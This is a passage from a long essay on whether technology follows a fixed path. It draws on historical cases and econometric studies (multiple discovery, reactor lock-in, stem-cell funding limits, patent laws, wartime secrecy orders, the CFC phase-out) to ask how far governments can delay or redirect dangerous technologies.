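All these models help with deciding how fast to advance, but few of them let a society choose a different path of development. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology passes through every level exactly once. The planner can leave a dangerous technology unused, but cannot change the order in which technologies are developed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this limit, and say that supporting vaccines while discouraging the technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research.

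In Jones's model, people can stop developing AI and give up further gains, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can do the same by refusing to raise the limit. Neither model includes a second technology that would provide the same benefits. Gan's company also has to pass through every level of capability, but it can make one important change to the order by building up safety knowledge first. In Clancy's model, people can hasten or delay the time of perils, and later science may make it less dangerous, but they can't choose a branch of biology that produces cures without also making weapons possible.

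Suppose the direct route to some goal takes 25 years at a state risk of 2 per cent a year, which gives about a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe. Going twice as fast reduces that chance to 22 per cent. A detour that takes 50 years at a risk of only 0.2 per cent a year reduces it to about 10 per cent, so the slower journey is much safer. An economist who modelled only the direct route would have recommended speed, and nothing in the equations would have revealed the mistake. For the same reason, when Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that catastrophe is certain if the hazard never falls towards zero, they have shown this only for the path they assumed.

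These models do not cover whether a detour exists in a particular case, which is an engineering question. A detour also protects people only if everyone takes it. If one country takes the 50-year route while another takes the direct one, and a catastrophe on either would destroy both, the first country gives up 25 years of benefits and still faces the 39 per cent risk.

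## Whether separate societies invent things in the same order

Most of the economic models assume that technology follows a single path. The ideal test of this assumption would be to rerun history many times and compare the order of inventions. The closest available evidence comes from inventors who knew nothing of each other's work and from societies that developed for thousands of years without contact.

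### Heilbroner's "grand avenue"

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". On his account, no society can reach the steam mill without first passing through the age of the hand mill, or the hydroelectric plant before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before electricity. He knew of no empirical studies of the question, and offered three pieces of evidence that he said fell short of proof:

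- Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are all working along one frontier of knowledge.
- Technology makes few leaps. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700.
- Many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. That would be strange if inventions arrived at random.

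Heilbroner also gave reasons to expect a fixed order. People can't apply knowledge they don't have, and they need the skill to make the parts. A steam engine requires large iron cylinders made with reasonable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries must also be able to adapt their products to the new machine. That takes specialized firms and a lot of capital, which a society accumulates slowly.

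These constraints limit how early an invention can come, but not how late. Heilbroner's sequence also mixes real prerequisites with things that merely happened first. A hydroelectric plant needs falling water, a turbine and a generator, but no steam engine. Steam-powered factories no doubt made the parts easier to produce, but he makes the stronger claim that steam power had to come first.

One of Heilbroner's footnotes also supports the other side. It quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner took such clusters as evidence that invention isn't random. But if there are 21 ways to fly, somebody who wants to fly can do without almost any particular flying machine. The uranium count gives less hope of avoiding the bomb, since a government that closed one route to it would still have three to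 close.

Heilbroner accepted that society influences the direction of technology. The French introduced interchangeable parts, and the English later did so independently, but the system failed in both countries for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

### Competition can make technology look autonomous

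Heilbroner thought that technology seems to run by itself mainly in periods when people are inventing quickly and have only rudimentary means of controlling the results. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for this, which he called military–economic adaptationism. If a new weapon or machine gives its users an advantage, competing states and firms that refuse it lose wars or customers until they copy it or disappear. Each government is free to refuse, but eventually nearly all the survivors have the technology, so its adoption looks inevitable.

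The effect depends on the scale. If one country's economy grows one percentage point a year faster than its neighbour's, it gains only about 10 per cent on the neighbour in ten years, which the neighbour's leaders can easily ignore. After a century, the economy is about 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise have been, which they probably can't ignore. Dafoe therefore thinks that historians who see human choice everywhere and determinists who see none may both be right, at different scales.

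For over two centuries after the 1630s, Japan's rulers kept most foreigners out and faced no serious military rival, and Japanese gunmakers changed their weapons very little. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan acquired modern weapons and industry within a couple of generations.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of many countries, Milner and Solstad argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion by more technologically advanced countries. They also point out that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. So when rival states end up with the same machines, this is mostly evidence of copying, and we learn little from it about whether each would have invented them alone.

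If competition sets the pace of technology, then how autonomous technology is depends on how fierce the competition is. An agreement that every major power trusted would remove much of the pressure, though a single government that held back would gain little. Competition also favors technologies that are useful to states and firms. Governments don't need their citizens to be able to make nuclear bombs from glass and batteries, so competition gives them no reason to develop that ability. But in the hardest case in the dependency diagram, the danger is a cheap by-product of something useful, and competition would spread both everywhere.

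### How often two people make the same discovery

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* adds the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented independently in the 1930s, and the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959. Sociologists call such cases multiples.

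Ogburn and Thomas (1922) compiled the classic list of parallel discoveries, with 148 entries, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. According to Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for every parallel discovery they could find between 1420 and 1901. One of their examples is the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. They suggested that it was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

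For the electric railway the answer is probably yes. But the search looked only for multiples, and without knowing how many discoveries had a single discoverer, one can't say what share the 148 represent. The list also relies on what inventors claimed, and it sometimes counts inventions as simultaneous when they were decades apart. The five men it credits with the steamboat include the Marquis de Jouffroy, whose boat ran in 1783, and Robert Fulton, whose boat ran in 1807. A gap of 24 years would matter to anyone who needed time to prepare for a new technology.

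The sociologist Robert Merton developed the argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He considered discoveries "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are focused on the problem. The last condition leaves considerable room for governance, because whoever funds research has a large say in which problems investigators focus on.

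More recent researchers have tried to measure what share of all discoveries in a field were made independently more than once. Clancy reviews their results in *How common is independent discovery?*, and the shares are surprisingly small.

| Who counted | What they examined | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom (1974) | A 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, who said whether others had beaten them to their current result | About 2.5% of projects |
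| Hill and Stein (2020) | Protein structures that teams deposited confidentially before publication, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues (2020) | 3,488 lasting new technical terms in evolutionary medicine | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) | US Patent Office decisions on who was first to invent | 0.02% of patents |

The protein study is the most convincing. Almost every team in that field deposits its structure in one database before publishing, so Hill and Stein could see nearly all the finished work, including work by pairs of teams that knew nothing of each other. The patent figure is a much narrower measure. It counts 1,329 official decisions, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications, and leaves out everyone who quietly gave up after learning that someone else had invented the same thing first.

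Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2 or 3 per cent a year, its publication is far from inevitable, with a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years.

But these are averages over all ideas, and most ideas are minor. Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, which is consistent with the averages. Suppose that 2 per cent of ideas are big, and that somebody else has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one in any year, but only a 2 per cent chance for each of the rest. The average is then only about 3 per cent a year. Yet after 20 years somebody else will almost certainly have found each big idea, while nobody else will have found two-thirds of the small ones. How soon somebody repeats a dangerous discovery therefore depends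 on which group it belongs to. An obvious route to a powerful weapon would attract many researchers, but it might take decades for somebody else to find a method like Ufimtsev's, whose use nobody around him recognized.

#### When scientists stop reading each other's work

A better test is to separate two groups of scientists and see whether they discover the same things. The First World War happened to separate scientists in this way. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), who found that scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that citations to the other side's recent work fell by 85 per cent. They compared paper titles and found that the two sides' topics drifted further apart in each year of the war. The drift stopped once the journals began arriving again, but the topics did not fully converge.

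The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for longer. Andrei Kolmogorov and his students in Moscow started new subjects that American mathematicians hardly studied. When contact resumed, Persi Diaconis of Harvard asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on such problems.

Both cases count against the idea that separated researchers simply repeat each other's work. But both sides in the Cold War built hydrogen bombs, rockets and computers. They weren't isolated from each other, since Soviet spies had copied the American plans for the first atomic bomb and each side knew roughly what the other could do. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between big ideas and small ones, because the superpowers converged on the technologies they badly wanted and diverged where researchers followed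 their own interests.

### Societies that developed apart

Twentieth-century mathematicians on both sides had learned from the same textbooks. The peoples of the Americas and of Eurasia had almost no contact for more than ten thousand years, so comparing them comes much closer to running history twice.

Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Universal Patterns in Cultural Evolution*, used Guttman scaling to look for a common order in the archaeological record. Traits form a perfect Guttman scale if they can be ranked so that any society with a higher trait also has all the lower ones. If writing ranks above trade, for instance, a society with writing but no trade counts as an error.

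They began with a random sample of 20 prehistoric societies from all over the world and eight traits, from trade between societies at the bottom to writing at the top. This gave 160 entries, and only two were errors. Because a scale of eight traits can fit well by chance, they then coded 289 societies for 15 traits. The best-fitting order was:

1. pottery
2. domesticated plants or animals
3. settled life
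4. differences of status or wealth
5. more than one person per square mile
6. reliance on food production
7. villages of over 100 people
8. metal production
9. social classes
10. towns of over 400 people
11. states
12. more than 25 people per square mile
13. wheeled transport
14. writing
15. money

Societies do not acquire these traits in random order. The published fit of 0.968 means that about 139 of the 4,335 entries break the order. Guessing each entry only from how common the trait was would produce about 1,260 errors, so the ladder eliminates almost nine-tenths of them.

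The result is weaker as evidence about invention. Some of the order is true by definition, because a society with more than 25 people per square mile also has more than one per square mile, and a town of over 400 people is also a settlement of over 100. Most of the traits are social conditions rather than technologies. And a snapshot of many societies does not directly show the order in which any of them changed. *Historical Inferences from Guttman Scales* questions inferring a historical order from such a snapshot, on logical and empirical grounds, after comparing 24 traits in 40 Mexican communities with the order in which the communities actually acquired them.

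Peregrine and his co-authors had partly anticipated this objection and checked their scale against the archaeological sequences of eight regions: the Yellow River, Nile and Indus valleys, Mesopotamia, West Africa, highland Mesoamerica, and highland and lowland Peru. The traits mostly appeared in the predicted order. But these aren't eight independent trials, because the peoples of Mesopotamia, the Nile and the Indus traded with one another, as did those of highland and lowland Peru.

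#### The exceptions

In five of the eight regions, people domesticated plants or animals before they made pottery, the reverse of the scale's order. This exception occurs only eight times among the 289 societies, always in places where people are thought to have domesticated plants or animals independently. Peregrine and colleagues do not explain it. The usual order of pottery and farming may describe how societies borrowed the two rather than how people invented them. If so, the scale overstates how uniform independent invention is, since most of the 289 societies must have got much of their technology from others.

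Wheels are another exception. They come just below writing on the scale, yet the Maya had writing and no wheeled transport. The Inca had neither, which fits the order better, but they still governed an empire of millions. Their officials kept accounts on knotted cords called khipu. So a large state needs some way to keep records, but apparently it doesn't have to be writing.

The dates of inventions vary much more between societies than the order does. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, and people in Mesoamerica began more than two thousand years later. Archaeology gives some support to the claim that isolated societies tend to reach farming, metals and states. Modern technology cannot be compared this way, because ships had connected the continents for two centuries by the time anyone built a steam engine that did useful work. The Industrial Revolution happened once and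 then spread, so nobody has observed a second society reach electricity or nuclear weapons on its own.

### Inventions that could have come much sooner

If prerequisites were all that mattered, people would invent things soon after they became possible. Often they haven't, and the reasons vary.

Potters in Mexico made small animal figures with wheels long before Columbus, so people there understood how a wheel turns on an axle. The usual explanation for the lack of carts is that they had no oxen or horses to pull them. That explains a lot, but not why they had no wheelbarrows, which a person can push. Europeans had draught animals and carts, yet they seem not to have used wheelbarrows until the Middle Ages, about a thousand years after people in China were using them.

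The optical telegraph, which Sandberg counts among the "sleeping beauties" of technology, is more relevant to governance. An operator sets large wooden arms in a certain position, and another operator several miles away reads the signal through a telescope and copies it. Telescopes existed from 1608, and Robert Hooke described such a system to the Royal Society in London in 1684, but Claude Chappe did not open the first long line, from Paris to Lille, until 1794. No new discovery was needed in between. A lone inventor could not have started small, because a single tower is useless. Chappe had a revolutionary government at war that was willing to pay for a whole chain of towers and their crews.

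Other inventions were delayed because no one had thought of them. Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, cites a historian's finding that the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Potter thinks such delays may be common.

Delays like these are the counterpart of the multiples, and nobody has properly counted either. Delays are harder to find, because we can tell an invention was late only after somebody has made it. Any list of delays therefore leaves out inventions that could have been made by now but haven't been, and some of those may be dangerous.

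### How an early lead becomes permanent

Even when people invent two technologies at the same time, they may keep only one. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained this in the 1980s with a model of *increasing returns*, in which a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because manufacturers learn to make it better.

Suppose that technologies A and B are both new. Half of all buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. To each buyer, a technology is worth 1 for every previous user, plus 3 if it is the one that the buyer prefers. Here is one possible run:

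| Buyer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers | A | A | B | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| Buys | A | A | B | A | B | A | A | A | **A** |
| A's lead | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The ninth buyer prefers B, which would be worth 3 + 2 = 5. But A already has six users and is worth 6, so this buyer chooses A, and so will everyone afterwards. This lock-in happens as soon as either technology leads by four users, which takes 16 buyers on average. B wins in half of all runs. Even someone who knew everything else about the technologies and the buyers could not predict the winner without knowing the order in which the buyers would arrive.

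The winner also doesn't have to be the better technology. Even if B would have been far superior with a thousand users, no buyer in this run would find out. The model leaves out some ways to overcome A's lead. A company that owned B could sell it at a loss until it caught up, or a new technology C could be so much better that A's lead no longer mattered.

In the model, timing also matters a great deal to a government that wants B. A payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to make the next buyer who prefers B choose it when A is four ahead, but it takes more than 47 when A is 50 ahead. This is an example of Collingridge's dilemma, because the payment needed is smallest before anyone has much experience of either technology.

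#### From submarines to power stations

The economist Robin Cowan found a real case of this in the history of nuclear power. In the early 1950s engineers could choose among many reactor designs, cooled with ordinary water, heavy water, gas or liquid metal, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity.

The US Navy wanted a compact and reliable engine for submarines, not cheap electricity. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, favoured a reactor that used ordinary water under pressure, a type of light-water reactor. The submarine *Nautilus* went to sea with one in 1955. When the US government wanted a civilian power station quickly, partly for prestige, it turned to Rickover's team, who adapted a naval design. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957.

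By then the industry had more experience with light-water reactors than with other designs. Westinghouse and General Electric extended that lead in the 1960s by selling light-water power stations at fixed prices, often at a loss. Britain and France had developed gas-cooled reactors, but France changed to light water around 1970. Canada continued with heavy water. Most of the world's power reactors today are light-water reactors.

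Some engineers believe that another reactor design would have been better if it had received the same investment, but nobody can settle this now because no other design did. Besides chance, fuel supply influenced which design countries chose. The United States already had plants for enriching uranium, which light-water reactors need, while Canada had good reason to prefer a design that could use natural uranium. Still, it is hard to argue that physics required the world's nuclear power stations to use a design derived from a submarine reactor.

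### What a few decades are worth

Independent societies seem to converge on broad capabilities such as growing food, keeping records and, if they compete, killing at a distance. Their designs vary much more, and they can develop the same capability decades or even millennia apart. This is roughly what one would expect if the completion conjecture held in the long run and path dependence determined everything before that.

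Whether a delay of decades is enough for safety depends on what people are waiting for. If a scientist keeps a dangerous method secret and a defence will be ready in ten years, safety depends on how likely someone else is to find the method each year.

| Yearly chance that somebody else finds it | Median wait | Chance that it is still unknown when the defence is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 74% |
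| 10% | 7 years | 35% |
| 50% | 1 year | 0.1% |

Keeping a discovery secret would probably work if others made it independently at the rate Clancy reports for ordinary discoveries. Secrecy would be nearly useless for a discovery that everybody is racing to make, and only changing the number of people racing would help.

Differences in design can matter even when a capability is certain to arrive. A determinist might say that the twentieth century was bound to produce nuclear reactors, and the kind of reactor still affected the risks of accidents and weapons. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 tended to gain power as its cooling water boiled away, whereas a light-water reactor tends to lose power. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied. Light-water reactors carry a weapons risk too, because a country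 that enriches uranium for power stations can go on to enrich it for bombs.

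## Measured effects of laws and funding on what gets invented

The history of nuclear reactors suggests that a government's early choices can decide which design an industry adopts. But it is a single case, and nobody can observe how reactors would have developed in the 1950s without the US Navy. Economists have better evidence when a rule changes for one field, country or group of firms but not for similar ones. The unaffected group gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the change.

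### Four outcomes of a restriction

When a government restricts a technology and research on it falls, people may have stopped developing it, delayed it, moved the work abroad or switched to a substitute. These outcomes leave different evidence, and some give much more protection than others.

| Outcome | Research at home | Research elsewhere | Protection against a worldwide danger |
|---|---|---|---|
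| Stopped | Falls and stays low | Does not rise | Lasts as long as the restraint does |
| Delayed | Falls, then recovers | Changes little | Gives people time to prepare |
| Moved abroad | Falls | Rises | Little or none |
| Replaced | Shifts to the alternative | Often shifts too | Good, if the alternative is safer |

Anyone who studies only one country, or only a few years, can easily mistake one outcome for another, such as relocation for a drop in total research. Suppose researchers at home and abroad each run 100 projects, and a ban drives 60 of the domestic ones abroad. Work at home falls by 60 per cent, but the world total doesn't change. An economist who compared domestic with foreign projects would find an even larger effect, because the ratio between them falls by 75 per cent, from 1 to 0.25.

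### Separating a policy from a trend

In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin and his colleagues isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain the cells, so public funding was controversial. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on the cell lines that already existed, but not for creating new lines or working on them. Private donors and state governments could still fund both.

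This restriction was unusual because no federal grants for such research had existed before. But the previous administration had invited applications in 2000, and scientists expected generous support. They also found the approved lines disappointing because mouse cells had contaminated most of them. Laboratories using newer lines had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

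Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to measure what the policy did to American research. They couldn't simply compare the years before and after 2001, because the field was new and growing quickly everywhere. Their method has several steps:

1. They took the founding papers of the field from a government report of June 2001, which gave them 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells.
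2. For each year, they counted the later papers that cited these 16 and noted whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. Citations are an imperfect measure, but anyone who built on the early work would almost certainly have cited at least one of the papers.
3. They compared American follow-up work with follow-up work elsewhere, which removes growth that was common to all countries.
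4. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that also took off in 1998. The policy did not affect that field, and scientists could not easily switch between the two. It shows how the American position was changing anyway.
5. They attributed the remaining difference to the policy.
6. They also estimated the effect year by year, to see whether the United States had already been falling behind before the policy.

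Economists call this approach *difference-in-differences*. Some invented numbers of follow-up papers show why each comparison is needed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cells, United States | 100 | 120 |
| Stem cells, elsewhere | 100 | 240 |
| RNA interference, United States | 100 | 300 |
| RNA interference, elsewhere | 100 | 360 |

After the restriction, American stem-cell papers fell by half relative to those from other countries, even though their number rose by 20 per cent (top row). But the United States was also losing ground in RNA interference, where its ratio to the rest of the world fell from 1 to 0.83. If stem cells had followed the same trend, American scientists would have produced 0.83 × 240, or about 200 papers. They produced 120, a shortfall of 40 per cent.

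The actual shortfall was about that size. Furman and colleagues estimate that American follow-up work was 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, their estimates no longer showed a statistically significant difference between American follow-up work and work in other countries.

The figure for 2001 is a little suspicious, because Bush did not announce the policy until August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Most of the papers published that year must have come from work done before the announcement. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers. They may be right, but then part of the measured effect comes from fear of a restriction rather than the restriction itself.

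The result also depends on the comparison field. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells instead of RNA interference, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They had expected this comparison to be misleading because scientists who gave up on human embryonic cells could easily switch to the other kinds, so the policy could affect the comparison field too.

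### Where the stem-cell research went

Scientists with money and connections recovered fastest. The shortfall averaged about 33 per cent at the 25 leading American research universities and 46 per cent at other American institutions. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, which had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but did not fall noticeably afterwards.

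*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, finding no significant effect on the total amount of American work apart from a short lag in the early 2000s. It counts publications instead of citations and follows the field until 2010. American scientists contributed to 34 per cent of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem-cell research.

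Both studies are consistent with a delay of several years followed by recovery. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early shortfall would hardly affect the total of 1,847. It is also possible that the United States, where Thomson made the discovery, would otherwise have had a larger share of this field than of the others.

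Some of the work moved to places with more funding or looser rules. Vakili and colleagues found that publications grew quickly in the US states that began funding this research in 2005 and 2006, and fell in the states that never did. State governments provided $250 million in 2007. Little state money had reached laboratories by 2004, when the recovery began, so it cannot explain the start of the recovery, but it probably helped later. American scientists also wrote 3.9 times as many papers with colleagues in countries with permissive rules as with colleagues in restrictive ones, versus 1.5 times as many in the comparison fields.

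The largest differences were between countries that permitted human embryonic stem cell research and countries that restricted it by law or strong social norms. Restrictive countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, contributed to 25 per cent of papers on RNA interference but only 11 per cent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Permissive countries contributed to 37 and 54 per cent respectively. These figures compare totals rather than changes over time, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the gap. Still, legal restrictions seem to have reduced research at home more than the American limits on funding did, while scientists elsewhere carried on.

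Even a large fall in research may delay a discovery only briefly. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance per year of finding something dangerous. The chance that at least one finds it within a year is 65 per cent. If a restriction closes six of them, roughly matching the largest fall in American follow-up work, the chance is still 34 per cent. The median wait rises from about eight months to about twenty. A count of papers would show a very large effect, but the restriction would give people who needed ten years to prepare a defence only about one extra year.

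Sandberg thinks that bans generally affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves, because scientists and companies usually work in the open and want to obey the law. In his example, the prohibition of recreational drugs drastically reduced research into how people might use them, while criminals went on inventing new drugs and better ways to make old ones. This pattern would make a ban on a dangerous technology risky, because the people most likely to develop a defence would stop first.

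Cutting research funding in general may have wider effects than restricting one field, because fewer researchers can find another source of money. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy and two colleagues asked what might have happened if the US National Institutes of Health's budget had been 40 per cent smaller. More than half of the drugs they examined, all approved since 2000, had patents citing research that the agency would probably not have funded with the smaller budget. This suggests that funding decisions affect inventions far beyond the projects a government supports, although some of these drugs might still have been developed, because a patent may cite a paper that its inventors could have done without.

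### What inventors do without patents

Governments also influence invention by deciding who may profit from it. In the mid-nineteenth century, Switzerland and Denmark had essentially no patent protection, while most of their neighbours offered inventors exclusive rights for ten years or more. Patent counts can't show what difference this made, because a country without a patent law has no patents to count. Even where patents existed, inventors often did without them. Moser (2012) found that 89 per cent of the British innovations at London's Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 were not patented.

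Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, used data on exhibits from the catalogues of the 1851 exhibition and the 1876 Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia. Local and national committees had selected the exhibits for novelty and usefulness, whether or not they were patented. The data for northern Europe covered about 18,000 exhibits.

Moser found no clear effect of patent laws on how much people invented. Switzerland, which had no patents, sent 110 exhibits to London per million inhabitants, second only to Belgium with 117. But inventors in countries without patents concentrated on different industries. The table gives her estimates of the share of exhibits in two industries, adjusted for population and income.

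| | Countries without patents | Countries with patents |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific instruments, 1851 | 28% | 8% |
| Scientific instruments, 1876 | 19% | 6% |
| Food processing, 1851 | 2% | 4% |
| Food processing, 1876 | About 25% | Nearly 16% |

Moser explains the pattern by how easily inventions can be kept secret. The inventor of a machine needs a patent because rivals can take the machine apart and copy it, whereas a better way of making a watch spring is much easier to hide. Twelve German experts tried and failed to work out how a Swiss exhibitor had made his springs, and one group of Swiss watchmakers took no apprentices from 1823 to 1840 to protect a technique. British patenting fits this explanation. Fewer than one in ten British exhibits of scientific instruments had a patent, compared with almost four in ten exhibits of manufacturing machinery.

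The evidence is better for instruments than for food. Moser points out that the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, for political reasons, and that the share of food processing among Dutch exhibits rose from 11 per cent in 1851 to 36 per cent in 1876. But the estimated share also rose by about 12 percentage points in countries with patents, which leaves about 13 of the Dutch increase of 25 points to explain. In proportional terms, there is nothing left to explain, because the Dutch share slightly more than tripled while the share in countries with patents quadrupled. With so few countries, the result can depend on which measure one uses.

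Only two countries without patents exhibited at each fair, and Switzerland had made watches long before 1851. Denmark had no reputation for watchmaking, but instruments still made up 23 per cent of its exhibits. The journal version, Moser (2005), reaches the same conclusion about the direction of invention from nearly 15,000 innovations.

Patent laws may also affect the amount of invention, depending on their terms. Donges and Selgert (2021) studied the German states, whose patent laws differed until 1877. The number of world's fair exhibits rose after states adopted the Prussian law. Donges and Selgert think this law encouraged competition and let knowledge spread more freely. A government that wanted to discourage a dangerous field might therefore consider refusing patents in it. But Moser's results suggest that the inventors who stayed would concentrate on whatever they could keep secret,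 and regulators would find it harder to see what they were doing.

### Compulsory secrecy

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. From July 1940, examiners sent militarily relevant applications to a special division. If any reviewing agency recommended secrecy, the office stopped processing the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one application in 25, and lifted nearly all those still in force on 30 November 1945.

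In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. He could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as others of the same type and year, which could be mistaken for evidence that secrecy encourages people to build on an invention.

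Gross therefore compared firms with a large share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders to firms with a small share, before and after the war. The heavily affected firms became less likely to patent in the same areas of technology, and the difference lasted until at least 1960, fifteen years after most of the orders had ended. The difference was largest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Gross suggests that once a firm had moved its researchers and equipment to other work, moving them back was expensive.

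Gross compared secret patents with each other to study the effect on other inventors. Most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1941 stayed secret much longer than one from early 1945. Patents that stayed secret longer received fewer citations, which Gross attributes to follow-on inventions that were never made. According to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from ITIF, a Washington think tank, Gross found in an earlier version of the study that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940.

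Secrecy also delayed products. Gross collected 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents and looked for them in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues. By 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups of terms.

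The secrecy orders also seem to have achieved their purpose. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in print until after the war. This is some evidence against von Neumann's pessimism about keeping military science separate from open science, but it covers only about five years, which is as long as he had allowed that the separation might last.

Some of the firms that stopped patenting may have kept their inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks most of them changed their research instead, because the effect was strongest among small firms, while large firms would find it easier to switch to trade secrets. He also had to leave out the Manhattan Project, whose patents stayed secret after 1945. His results therefore cover inventions such as radar and synthetic rubber, but not the atomic bomb, the technology that people most feared.

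Gross treats the lost inventions as a drawback, but if a technology were dangerous enough, preventing inventions would be the aim. In that case, it would matter who kept working on it. Small firms without government contracts left the restricted fields, while firms that worked for the government were much less affected. Compulsory secrecy thus seems to have left fewer firms working in these fields, which could make development easier to supervise but would not reassure anyone who feared what the government itself might build.

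### Replacing a harmful technology

Governments have also tried to change what inventors want to work on. In a 2016 article, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Philippe Aghion and four colleagues studied whether higher fuel prices shifted invention in the car industry from "dirty" patents, for internal combustion engines, to "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles.

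Aghion and his colleagues compared companies in the same year, because other things that change over time, such as the quality of batteries, would distort a comparison between years when fuel was expensive and years when it was cheap. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and companies depend on different markets. If the fuel price rises in Germany, a company that depends heavily on German buyers has a stronger reason to respond than one that sells mainly in the United States. The researchers estimated each company's exposure from the countries where it had filed patents in the past.

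A 10 per cent rise in the fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and about 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. But companies tended to keep inventing dirty technologies if they had mostly done so before, or if their inventors lived near others working on combustion engines. In a simulation, fuel prices about 40 per cent higher led clean technology to overtake dirty technology in roughly fifteen years, measured by patents rather than cars on the road.

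This habit is a form of lock-in that would help clean technology stay ahead once it took the lead, even if the fuel tax later fell. A government may therefore need to support such a change only for a while, whereas it must enforce a ban for as long as people want the banned technology.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays but damaged the ozone layer, are a clearer case of replacement. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production by half, and they later decided to end it almost completely. The environmental economist Eugenie Dugoua counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned CFC substitutes and compared them with those that mentioned similar industrial chemicals outside the treaty. After 1987, work on the substitutes grew several times over relative to the comparison chemicals, and it remained higher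 into the 1990s. This is evidence against the claim, sometimes made, that replacing CFCs was easy because chemical companies already had substitutes.

This suggests that the treaty led companies to develop many of the substitutes. Consistent with this, Du Pont, the leading manufacturer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new American regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in the mid-1980s, when regulation became likely again. Measuring the treaty's effect from 1987 may understate it, because companies had begun to prepare before governments signed.

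In the earlier dependency diagram, CFCs were B, the dangerous route to a goal, and the substitutes were C. Governments could close off B because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs in large factories, and those companies could earn money from the substitutes. Hardly anybody wanted CFCs for their own sake, as a government might want a weapon. But many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

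### Experiments on how groups invent

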